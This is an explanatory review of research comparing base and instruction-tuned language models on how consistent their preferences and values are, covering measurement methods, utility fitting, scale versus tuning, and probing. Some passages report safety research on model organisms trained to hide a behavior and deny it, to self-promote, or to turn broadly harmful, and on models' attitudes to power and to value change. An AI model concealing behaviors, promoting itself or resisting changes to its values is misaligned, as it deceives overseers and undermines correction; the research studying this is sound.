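# Base and instruction-tuned language models compared on the consistency of their preferences and values

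## Matched checkpoints and the kinds of consistency they are tested for

Developers train a large language model to predict text by giving it trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, papers and code, and adjusting its weights so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. This pretraining produces a base model. Further training on conversations, ratings and checkable problems turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, or chat model, such as those used in ChatGPT. Researchers can ask both versions which of two outcomes is better, or whether a policy is fair, and measure how consistent the answers are. Comparing the two versions at several sizes can show how much of that consistency comes with scale and how much appears only after tuning.

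The difference between base and tuned models matters to a dispute over whether more capable AI will pursue goals more coherently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent, emergent value systems, on the evidence that one score per outcome predicts many of their choices. If that coherence grows with size in base models, it emerges without developers choosing it, and they should expect more of it in larger models. If it appears only with tuning, it depends on the data and rewards developers picked, and different choices might produce something else. The same tuning could also have a stronger effect on larger models, in which case tests on small models would understate how coherent larger ones will be. This evidence comes from answers to questions, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently in a questionnaire may still drift in a long task.

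### From base model to chat model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the change with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. A chat model answers that the capital is Paris.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, and the model learns to produce only the answers. SFT also teaches the model a chat template, which uses special markers to show who is speaking in each message. All the later stages rely on this template. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), every training run had to begin with SFT because it taught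 the models to put an option number where the answer belongs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in the classic recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns a score r for each answer, so that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on stored pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The preferences need not come from people. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half the preference pairs for the Olmo 3 models consist of an answer from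 a large model and one from a much smaller model, and nobody judged them.

A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model a reward when a program can confirm its result, as with a mathematics problem. Training recipes have since become more varied. Lambert describes recent models made by training several specialist models and distilling them into a single network, including Kimi K3, which used nine specialists.

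*Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Tuning therefore took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, though its share has grown quickly since.

A matched pair consists of a base model and the chat model that its developers made from it. The two share an architecture, parameter count and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference in their answers. Any stage of post-training can, and an ordinary pair doesn't separate the effects of the stages. Saving a checkpoint after each stage doesn't fully separate them either, because each checkpoint also reflects the earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* addresses this by comparing five training paths, including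 SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO and reinforcement learning in either order.

Base models can also have instruction data in their training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a fully open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and checkpoints from every stage. They deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the later part of base training, and in a test of one such mix, the base model's scores rose on every group of benchmarks. Comparing a base model from this family with its tuned version will therefore understate the effect of exposure to instructions. Other pairs are unavailable because the tuned model was released without its base model, as with Qwen 3 32B. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after tuning, using the same prompts and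 judge, but treats the result as preliminary because it covers a single family.

### What counts as consistent

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some definitions contradict each other, so it matters exactly which one a study used.

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to questions with the same meaning. Models often fail at this, even on matters of fact. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with sampling randomness turned off, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets drew conflicting answers.

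Order consistency means choosing the same content when the order of the options changes. Suppose a model gives tea a probability of 0.8 when tea is option A and 0.4 when it is option B. The average, 0.6, is a reasonable estimate of the model's preference for tea. The 0.2 difference from that average in each order is order bias, the effect of the option's position or letter. A model with neither a preference nor an order bias should give each label a probability of one half, according to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026).

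Related questions allow a harder test, because the answer to one constrains the answer to another. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) takes seven statements in ranked tiers and compares each one twenty times with the same fixed statement. To give an invented example, the statements might describe curing ten, a hundred and a thousand patients. A higher-ranked statement should never win less often than a lower-ranked one. A single reversal fails the strict version of this test, so the study also measures how closely the results match the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction. A model whose preferences mostly move the right way can do well on this second measure and badly on the strict test.

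Transitivity is the usual requirement for choices between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle. But a model chooses each option with some probability, so researchers have to decide how far above 50% that probability must be to count as a preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable answers are not irrational in themselves, since an agent with one fixed ranking can still make errors.

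A base model that imitates a mixture of writers can have cyclic preferences even if each writer's preferences are transitive. For example, it might imitate three equally common kinds of writer, who rank the outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB. It would then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Decisiveness is how far the choice probabilities are from an even split. A common measure is the average of |2P − 1|, which is 0 at P = 0.5 and 0.8 at P = 0.9. A model that always answers "A" is completely decisive but has no order consistency, while one that leans 51 to 49 along a fixed ranking is transitive but barely decisive. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) records decisiveness separately from order consistency, transitivity and agreement across framings, but it takes P from a fitted model with one score per outcome, so its measure of decisiveness partly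 depends on consistency. If a model always chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, its raw decisiveness would be 1, but the best fit to those three outcomes alone would give them equal scores and a decisiveness of 0. The distinction between decisiveness and consistency matters for matched pairs because tuning tends to make models more decisive. In the families that *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed, first-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage.

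These tests also do not measure whether a model's values are good. A model that always ranked cruelty above kindness would pass all of them. Novikova and colleagues similarly note that a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong.

### Questioning a model that only continues text

QSTN is a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, and an example in its *Guide* shows why a base model's preferences are hard to measure. The example asks Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, what one would most enjoy on a quiet afternoon, with reading, walking, cooking and music as the options. Given the question and its lettered options as plain text, the model continues with text about the survey, beginning "Each option is answered by a percentage". When the prompt ends with "Answer: (", it produces "A". The probabilities of the four letters are 0.658, 0.227, 0.054 and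 0.061. The model may favor reading or just the letter A, and a test with only one ordering of the options cannot show which.

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that reading probabilities off the options in this way became standard because free text from early base models was often impossible to interpret. The researcher takes the probability of each permitted answer token and divides it by the sum of those probabilities. This can make a preference look strong even when the model gave the permitted answers little probability. If a model puts 3% on "A", 1% on "B" and 96% on other continuations (invented figures again), the normalised preference for A is 75%.

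The alternative is to sample an answer and read it, which suits chat models better, and the two methods can disagree badly. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 public-opinion questions to six chat models, shuffling the options ten times. The most probable first token differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small, older model, and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The small model also appeared more consistent across the ten orders when judged by its text. Under the loosest instructions, the entropy of its answers, where lower means more consistent, was 1.19 by first token and 0.41 by text. Refusals may explain some of that consistency, since the model declined up to half the questions and a refusal looks the same in any order. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found the two methods within a few points of each other at nearly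 every checkpoint. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO, where sampled picks did not change until the reinforcement learning stage.

Few-shot prompts help base models by showing several worked examples before the real question. In preference questions, unlike arithmetic problems, no example answer is neutral, so the examples can sway the model's choice. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama2-70b-Chat a dummy question with "Answer: C", it chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32.1% when it was instructed to start with a letter.

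Researchers can also give the base model the chat template itself. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base then produces gibberish. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did get usable predictions this way. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on predicting human decisions in bargaining and similar games, and ran both kinds of model with plain text and with the template. Base models won 9.7 comparisons for every loss when each model had its native format, 5.0 when both had plain text and 5.3 when both had the template. Their advantage therefore comes largely from the weights, although format seems to have inflated it. However, the prompts left an answer field open for the next token, and the study dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its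 probability on the permitted answers. The results therefore exclude base models that could not handle the format.

The chat template also affects chat models' answers. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight matched pairs about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". The rate was 12% for base models, 36% for chat models given plain text and 53% for chat models with their template. So 24 points of the 41-point difference came from the change in weights and 17 from the template. If each model were tested only in its native format, all 41 points would appear to come from tuning.

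### When a format failure looks like an incoherent preference

While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried adding chat markers to the base model's training data. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had begun to include the markers in its answers, and most of the drop came from the scoring program failing to find the result, not from a loss of arithmetic ability.

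A scoring fault that would produce a suspicious zero on a mathematics test can pass for a real finding on a preference test. Suppose a hypothetical model has a perfectly stable ranking of three outcomes, but 60% of its answers are unreadable and the scoring software replaces them with coin flips. Each recorded choice then matches the true ranking with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the chance that three recorded choices form a cycle is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Pure coin-flipping gives 25%, so a model whose preferences contain no cycles would look nearly random. Software that instead replaced unreadable answers with the first option would overstate the model's consistency across paraphrases.

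Which answer format gives higher accuracy depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models on lettered options and on cloze questions, which compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Average accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, it was 89.1% with letters and 62.6% with cloze scoring. Whether base or chat models are more sensitive to the prompt also depends on what changes. *POSIX* (2024), which measures sensitivity to prompt wording and layout, found that chat models were generally less sensitive than their base models to changes in the template of a knowledge test, but usually more sensitive to other variations.

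### Varying size and tuning together

A two-by-two design compares matched base and instruction-tuned models at each of two sizes. The consistency scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 52 | 70 |
| Large | 60 | 90 |

The score rises by 38 points from the small base model (52) to the large chat model (90). Scale adds 8 points in the base model (60 − 52), and tuning adds 18 in the small model (70 − 52). The remaining 12 points are the interaction between scale and tuning, since tuning adds 30 points in the large model (90 − 60), 12 more than in the small one.

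Tuning's share of the 38-point gain depends on whether the model is enlarged or tuned first. Tuning adds 30 points (79% of the gain) if the base model is enlarged first, but 18 points (47%) if the small model is tuned first. When the interaction between size and tuning is large, no single figure describes tuning's share. A study of one matched pair, or of chat models alone at many sizes, cannot detect this interaction. It is also the hardest number to estimate precisely, because it depends on all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4.

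The prompt can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, tested Llama 3.1 base models on six sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. With the kind of instruction normally given to a chat model, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 4.48 and the 70-billion-parameter model 6.54. With worked examples and a lighter prompt, the same models averaged 36.88 and 49.21, so the gap grew from about 2 points to about 12. Question format causes a related problem. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, report that smaller base models need cloze questions, while larger ones can handle lettered options. A researcher who uses lettered options throughout may be measuring the size at which models become able to handle that format, while one who switches format with size changes two variables at once.

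## The view that consistency grows with model scale

Some researchers think that language models acquire coherent values as a by-product of becoming more capable. *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found that knowing some of a model's preferences helps a great deal in predicting the rest, and more so in better models. This contradicts a common belief that models repeat unrelated opinions from their training data, in which case some preferences would be little help in predicting others. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presents the finding as evidence that models develop "emergent utility functions".

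The argument starts from a standard result in decision theory. If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences contain no cycles, each outcome can be assigned a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Developers do not train models to rank a kayak against a rise in interest rates, so if one set of numbers predicts such choices, the researchers infer that the model has a general value system and is doing more than repeating its training data. They also distinguish these numbers from the scores of an RLHF reward model, which may not match the tuned model's preferences.

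### One score per outcome

The study used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time, as options A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only with a letter. They sampled ten answers with the options in each order, or 20 per pair.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a first set of scores. They then added pairs whose outcomes had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitted, and repeated. They favored close scores because a large gap usually makes the answer predictable. By default, this method uses 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000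 pairs, or 7% of the total, and about 180,000 answers from each model.

The scores come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who developed it in the 1920s for human judgments. Each outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx². The model treats every choice as if the chooser drew a utility for each option from its own bell curve and took the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

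P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose x has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 (invented figures). The difference in averages is 0.6, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model predicts that x is chosen with probability Φ(0.6), about 73%. Halving both standard deviations would raise this to Φ(1.2), about 88%, making the chooser more decisive without changing its ranking of the two outcomes.

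The formula gives x a more than 50% chance of being chosen exactly when x has the higher average score, so it cannot describe a cycle. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match more than two of the three choices. Accuracy is therefore a test of coherence, and the researchers measured it by holding some pairs out of the fit and counting how often the language model chose the higher-scoring outcome more often than the other.

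However, accuracy also depends on how decisively a model chooses. A model with a perfectly fixed ranking might choose the better of two similar outcomes only 55% of the time. In 20 independent answers, the majority would then favor the better outcome about 67% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties, so even the true scores could not predict more than 67% of such results. If the model chose the better outcome 90% of the time, the majority would almost always favor it. A rise in accuracy can therefore come from more decisive choices under the same ranking, from fewer contradictions, or from both.

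### How the measures changed with capability

The researchers ordered the models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In the later conference version of *Utility Engineering*, held-out accuracy correlated with MMLU score at 0.756. Held-out accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, and 50.3% when the researchers fitted utilities to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random.

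Decisiveness rose as well. Average confidence, the share of answers favoring the more popular option in each pair, was 90.3% for GPT-4o, or 0.81 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is certainty. The random program scored 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten and ten. The researchers accept that a model could be confident even if its preferences were arranged meaninglessly, so they also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. The rate of cycles fell steeply as MMLU scores rose and was below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's rate was a little higher, at about 2.5% if the paper's logarithms are base 10.

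Some of the trends concern more than how models rank options. An agent that maximizes expected utility should value a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The researchers scored gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing and compared each score with that average. The discrepancy shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The researchers used the same scores to study models' attitudes to power and to having their values changed.

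Averaging over the two orders has a large effect on all of these results. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that a model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they record such pairs as 50–50. They show that the utilities fit much better after averaging. The car example is persuasive for GPT-4o, since the order bias appears just where a sensible person would be undecided. But a weak model that answers "A" to nearly everything might only have trouble with the format, and averaging would record that as indifference too.

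Scores also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabeled the options or placed the question in the middle of a long programming task. The researchers report these checks for two capable chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the results cannot show that robustness to wording grows with scale.

Different models' utilities also became more alike as MMLU scores rose. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining data drives this, because developers train on overlapping text and large models already converge in how they represent facts. This is reasonable, but there are at least two other explanations. Developers tune their models toward much the same helpful assistant, and better models may be closer to that target. Noise could also produce some of the effect. If two models' true preferences correlate at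 0.9, but only half of the variation in each set of fitted scores reflects those preferences, the fitted scores will correlate at 0.45. If that proportion rises to 95%, the correlation rises to about 0.86, even though the models' true preferences are no more alike.

### A list of chat models

*Utility Engineering* describes 18 open and 5 proprietary models in its text, but its appendix lists 33 models, including 28 open ones, and labels them all as chat models. They range from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. None is a base checkpoint, although base versions of many are publicly available. The trend therefore covers only post-trained models and cannot separate the effect of scale from that of tuning. In the invented two-by-two example, such a study would show the chat models' 20-point gain with size but not the base models' smaller gain of 8 points.

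"Scale" in these graphs also means MMLU accuracy, which depends on more than parameter count. The list includes Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size. Newer models usually have more pretraining data and more elaborate post-training, and either could improve both MMLU accuracy and coherence. MMLU questions also have lettered options, like the preference questions, so a model that struggles to connect a letter with its content will appear to lack both knowledge and coherent preferences.

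A defender of the scale view can reply that the trend spans model families from several companies with different tuning recipes, and that tuning has traditionally used a small fraction of the training computation. These points make it less likely that one company's choice of data explains the whole trend, but larger models may still gain more coherence from the same tuning.

Later studies confirm that the scores fit well, but they add less support for a trend with scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 fits was 88.9%. These outcome sets are narrower than the original 500, so the figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6%,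 slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%, which suggests that the way developers train a model can make up for a large difference in size on this test.

Preference cycles are also so rare in current models that there is little room for improvement. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Qwen 3 8B had the lowest transitivity, at 0.957, while OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B had perfect scores. This fits the view that consistency grows with scale, but the scores span only about four points. The paper also counts Llama 3.1 8B Instruct among its "base models", so its results can't replace a test of real base checkpoints. *Incoherent Values?* used a harder test that varies the amounts at stake, and found the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini more coherent than GPT-5.4, at 74.3% against 58.6%.

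### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked, because answering "A" or "B" about global poverty has no consequences for the model. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of these models score near the maximum on MMLU.

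One set of tasks consisted of 200 questions in ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora. For the tenth, the researchers had a language model produce questions that might have prompted essays that models had written with complete freedom. Each model chose between tasks in 900 pairs, with the order within each pair randomized. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles in their choices (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences, a measure of decisiveness (correlation 0.51).

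Some of the decline in cycles could be a result of the increase in decisiveness. The researchers counted cycles in the choices the models actually made, apparently one choice per pair, and a single choice can go against a stable preference by chance. In the earlier example, choices that matched a fixed ranking 70% of the time formed cycles in 21% of triples. If they matched it 90% of the time, the figure would be 9%.

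Position bias complicates the trend further. It was most extreme in Llama 3.3 70B, which favored whichever question came first by 483 Elo points. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. On tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work assignments, the same model's bias was 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favor of the first task. A model this biased produces cycles regardless of any preferences among the tasks, because its choices depend mostly on the order, which is random.

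When Wang and colleagues removed every model with a bias of 200 points or more, 14 remained for the Quora questions. The correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 95% confidence interval for the −0.60 correlation runs from about −0.86 to −0.10, so the trend probably remains, but its size is very uncertain. For GDPval tasks, the filter left 13 models and a correlation of −0.25, which is compatible with no trend. The researchers concede that a few weak models with strong position bias and many cycles may have inflated the GDPval result.

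They nevertheless regard the unfiltered figures as more representative, arguing that a model that contradicts itself because of position is as incoherent as one with a muddled ranking. This argument is fair if the worry is that somebody could exploit the contradictions, since their cause would not matter. It is less convincing as evidence about values, because a model can lose its position bias without any change in what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* takes the opposite approach, averaging position bias away and calling the remainder indifference. The two studies agree on the direction of the trend but count different things as incoherence.

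Whether a model reasons before answering may explain part of the difference. All six models that the filter removed from the Quora analysis answered without reasoning first. Across the full set, models that never reason had an average position bias of 230 points on these questions, against 94 for models that always or sometimes do. The six lowest-ranked models all answered without reasoning. Developers train models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning in post-training, so the capability trend is partly a comparison between models with different post-training.

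A check in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. The researchers recalculated their correlations with six other measures, including the model's release date. Release date correlated with cycles on the Quora questions at −0.69, about as strongly as the intelligence index did. Newer models are more coherent, but they also differ from older ones in nearly every aspect of how they were developed.

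Wang and colleagues also argue that many of the preferences themselves are emergent, because no obvious training objective explains them. Models avoided long versions of tedious jobs, such as alphabetizing, more than long versions of creative ones, even though developers often reward them for tedious work. They nearly always preferred reflective questions based on their own free writing to questions that real people had asked. These findings count against the idea that companies chose every preference on purpose, but post-training may still have produced these preferences as unintended side effects. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a base-model comparison among the paper's limitations, and say that without one they cannot test which preferences emerge from pretraining.

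### Looking for utilities inside a base model

Researchers can get around a base model's trouble with questionnaires by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can predict an outcome's utility from the activations alone, they must contain that information in an accessible form. In *Utility Engineering*, such probes performed close to chance on Llama 3.2 1B and improved through the 8B and 70B models. All three were again chat models, so this too is a trend across post-trained checkpoints.

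The LessWrong post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* did include a base model. Its author had the instruction-tuned version of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs drawn from 10,000 tasks, and used the choices to fit a Thurstonian utility to each task. The author then gave the model one task at a time, recorded its activations, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from them. The author also trained a probe on activations from the base version, still using the instruction-tuned model's utilities as the target. This comparison varied tuning and held size fixed, the reverse of the studies above.

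To make the test harder, the author trained each probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the one left out. A probe that had learned only that the model likes mathematics would be little help with fiction. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.82 with the chat model's activations, 0.63 with the base model's, and 0.35 with a small text-embedding model, which turns a passage into numbers that represent its meaning. The gap between chat and base was widest for harmful requests and other safety-related topics, and for mathematics and coding, areas where developers concentrate their post-training.

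The 0.63 means that by the end of pretraining, the network already represents features of tasks that predict what the chat model will later choose, so post-training did not have to create them from nothing. This lends some support to the idea that a chat model's preferences are built from what the network learned in pretraining.

The probe result in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* does not show that base Gemma has preferences. The author never asked the base model to choose anything, and the utilities came from a different checkpoint. In the comments, a reader objected that the embedding model used as a baseline was too small for a fair comparison. The author then tried the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which came close to the base model's result. An embedding model represents text and does not choose between tasks, so most of what the probe found in base Gemma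 could be a good description of each task.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 also does not measure how much preference tuning added, because the author read the chat model's activations at a marker that opens the assistant's turn and the base model's at the last token of the prompt. As the author acknowledged, post-training may simply teach a network to gather information at that marker. The commenter proposed a better test that uses two models with different preferences. If each model's activations predict its own choices better than the other model's activations do, the probe detects more than a description of the task.

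The post offers two interpretations of the base model result. Pretraining may teach a network to represent what the character it is currently writing would value, and tuning may then reuse those representations for the assistant. Or the base model may have only descriptive features that correlate with value, much as an animal might register that an action leads to food without that being a desire. Probe accuracy is consistent with both interpretations, so distinguishing them requires intervening on the activations to see whether the model's choices change.

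Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, made that intervention on the chat version of Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. As they increased the strength from one extreme to the other, the chance that the model chose the favored task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. Their chat-model probes also beat the large embedding model, so they captured more than a description of the tasks. The same method did not produce a comparable swing in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, and the researchers say model size may matter. An equivalent test of the scale view would fit utilities to the choices made by base models of several sizes, then steer those choices.

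Such a test would also have to identify which character the base model was writing. In the forum experiment, instructions such as "You hate cheese" gave chat Gemma new utilities that correlated at only 0.11 with its usual ones, so the same weights can evidently produce different rankings. Post-training gives a chat model a default character whose ranking researchers can measure, whereas a base model's choices depend on which character the prompt leads it to imitate.

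## The view that post-training produces stable preferences

Pretraining text comes from many people who disagree, and a base model has to predict all of them. A prompt usually leaves some doubt about who is writing, so the model's answer averages over the possible speakers. Post-training teaches the model to write as one speaker, the assistant, in nearly every conversation. On this view, a chat model's answers agree with each other because they come from the same character.

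If s stands for a speaker, a base model's probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = Σ P(s | prompt) × P(A | s).

Suppose half the plausible speakers choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time (the figures are invented). The model then chooses A half the time, although no speaker is undecided. Rewording the question can also reverse the model's preference without any change in the speakers' own preferences. If one wording makes the first kind of speaker 70% likely and another makes it 30% likely, the probability of A falls from 66% to 34%. Now suppose tuning makes the first kind of speaker 95% likely with the first wording and 90% likely with the second. The model then chooses A 86% and 82% of the time, so it has become more decisive and less sensitive to wording.

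This argument doesn't require post-training to teach new preferences, since the assistant may be a character that the base model could already write. If so, a long prompt that makes the speaker's identity obvious should make a base model more consistent without any tuning. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the assistant's preferences are coherent. If the character has cyclic preferences, the tuned model will reproduce the cycle more reliably than the base model does. A base model should already be consistent on questions where nearly all speakers agree, such as whether curing a patient is better than losing a wallet.

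In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), Daniel Tan and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment similarly suggest that models have an assistant with mostly coherent preferences up to the end of instruction tuning, and that further training may degrade the assistant.

### Ten instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B

An early study, *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024), compared LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, with ten versions of it, each produced by supervised fine-tuning on a different instruction dataset. It found that instruction tuning improved consistency, as this view predicts, but it tested facts and language tasks rather than preferences.

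| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst MMLU accuracy across three wordings of the instruction | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 points |
| Same top prediction when a factual statement is paraphrased | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% |
| Consistency under paraphrase in classification tasks | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% |
| Consistency under negation in classification tasks | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% |

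Results were most mixed on the factual test, which used pairs such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". Only six of the ten tuned versions beat LLaMA by more than 1.4 points, the threshold the researchers set from LLaMA's variation between prompts. The version tuned on the oasst1 dataset scored lower than the base model.

Fierro and colleagues also examined the vectors that the models compute for whole sentences. A model that represents meaning well should give paraphrases more similar vectors than sentences with different meanings. This gap in similarity was larger in the tuned models than in LLaMA in 28 of 30 comparisons (ten tuned models on three datasets). The improvements in consistency also appeared in the T5-XL family, but only partly in Falcon-7B.

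The researchers explain the factual results by how the network recalls facts. When they decoded its internal state at the subject's name, they found more words associated with the subject in every tuned model than in LLaMA. Tuning had apparently improved recall, which made answers more consistent unless tuning also weakened the later step in which the network extracts the answer. The researchers had expected consistency to improve because instruction datasets contain many phrasings of the same task, which could teach a model to ignore differences in wording. Either process could make answers more consistent without selecting one character.

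The models compared differed in tuning but not in size. However, the researchers also gave LLaMA and its tuned versions different prompts, choosing the most natural format for each, so some of the difference in results may come from the prompts rather than the tuning.

### Training documents into a chat model

More recent evidence on preferences comes from "model organisms", models that safety researchers deliberately give a known fault, such as a hidden loyalty, to practice detecting and studying it. Tan and colleagues measured the preferences of several collections of these models. Some had been trained to play a character, through DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning. Others had learned a concealed behavior from synthetic documents and were then trained not to confess to it. A third collection had been trained on narrowly harmful data and had become harmful in other areas. Almost every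 altered model was less decisive than the chat model it came from. In the third collection, decisiveness fell consistently across model sizes, but it fell less in weaker models, whose scores had less room to fall.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used the same 500 items to test whether the damage depends on which checkpoint receives the extra training. They asked each model for 12,500 comparisons and fitted one score per item, much as in *Utility Engineering*, but with the same variance for every item. From these scores they calculated decisiveness, which is 100 times the mean of |2P − 1| over all possible pairs, where P is the fitted probability that the model prefers one item to the other. A decisiveness of 65.3 means that the favored option in a pair has an average probability of about 83%. At 33.4, the average is about 67%.

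This measure partly reflects consistency, as do others that take P from fitted scores. In a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, raw decisiveness was 98.2, but order consistency was 69.8 and fitted decisiveness was 62. The researchers randomized the order of the options, which keeps order bias from favoring particular items but doesn't remove it from the answers. A fall in fitted decisiveness can therefore mean weaker preferences, more order bias, or both.

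The extra training consisted of about 40,000 synthetic documents for each of four behaviors. These were reports, letters and articles about a fictional AI system that, for instance, puts animal welfare first or subtly promotes itself. The usual method trains the chat model directly on the documents. Nutter and colleagues propose "grafting", which trains the base model on them, records the change in its weights, and adds that change to the chat model. If Δ is the change, the grafted model is

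θ_chat + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_base).

The right-hand side is the base model plus the effects of the documents and of post-training. If these two effects can simply be added, grafting approximates a model that was trained on the documents before post-training. The decisiveness scores were as follows.

| Model | Untouched chat model | Documents trained into the chat model | Grafted from the base model |
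|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting avoided 35% of the loss in Qwen, 73% in Llama and 61% in DeepSeek, a model with 284 billion parameters. The Qwen and Llama scores are averages over the four behaviors, and grafting did better on all of them. The DeepSeek scores come from one behavior and a single training run.

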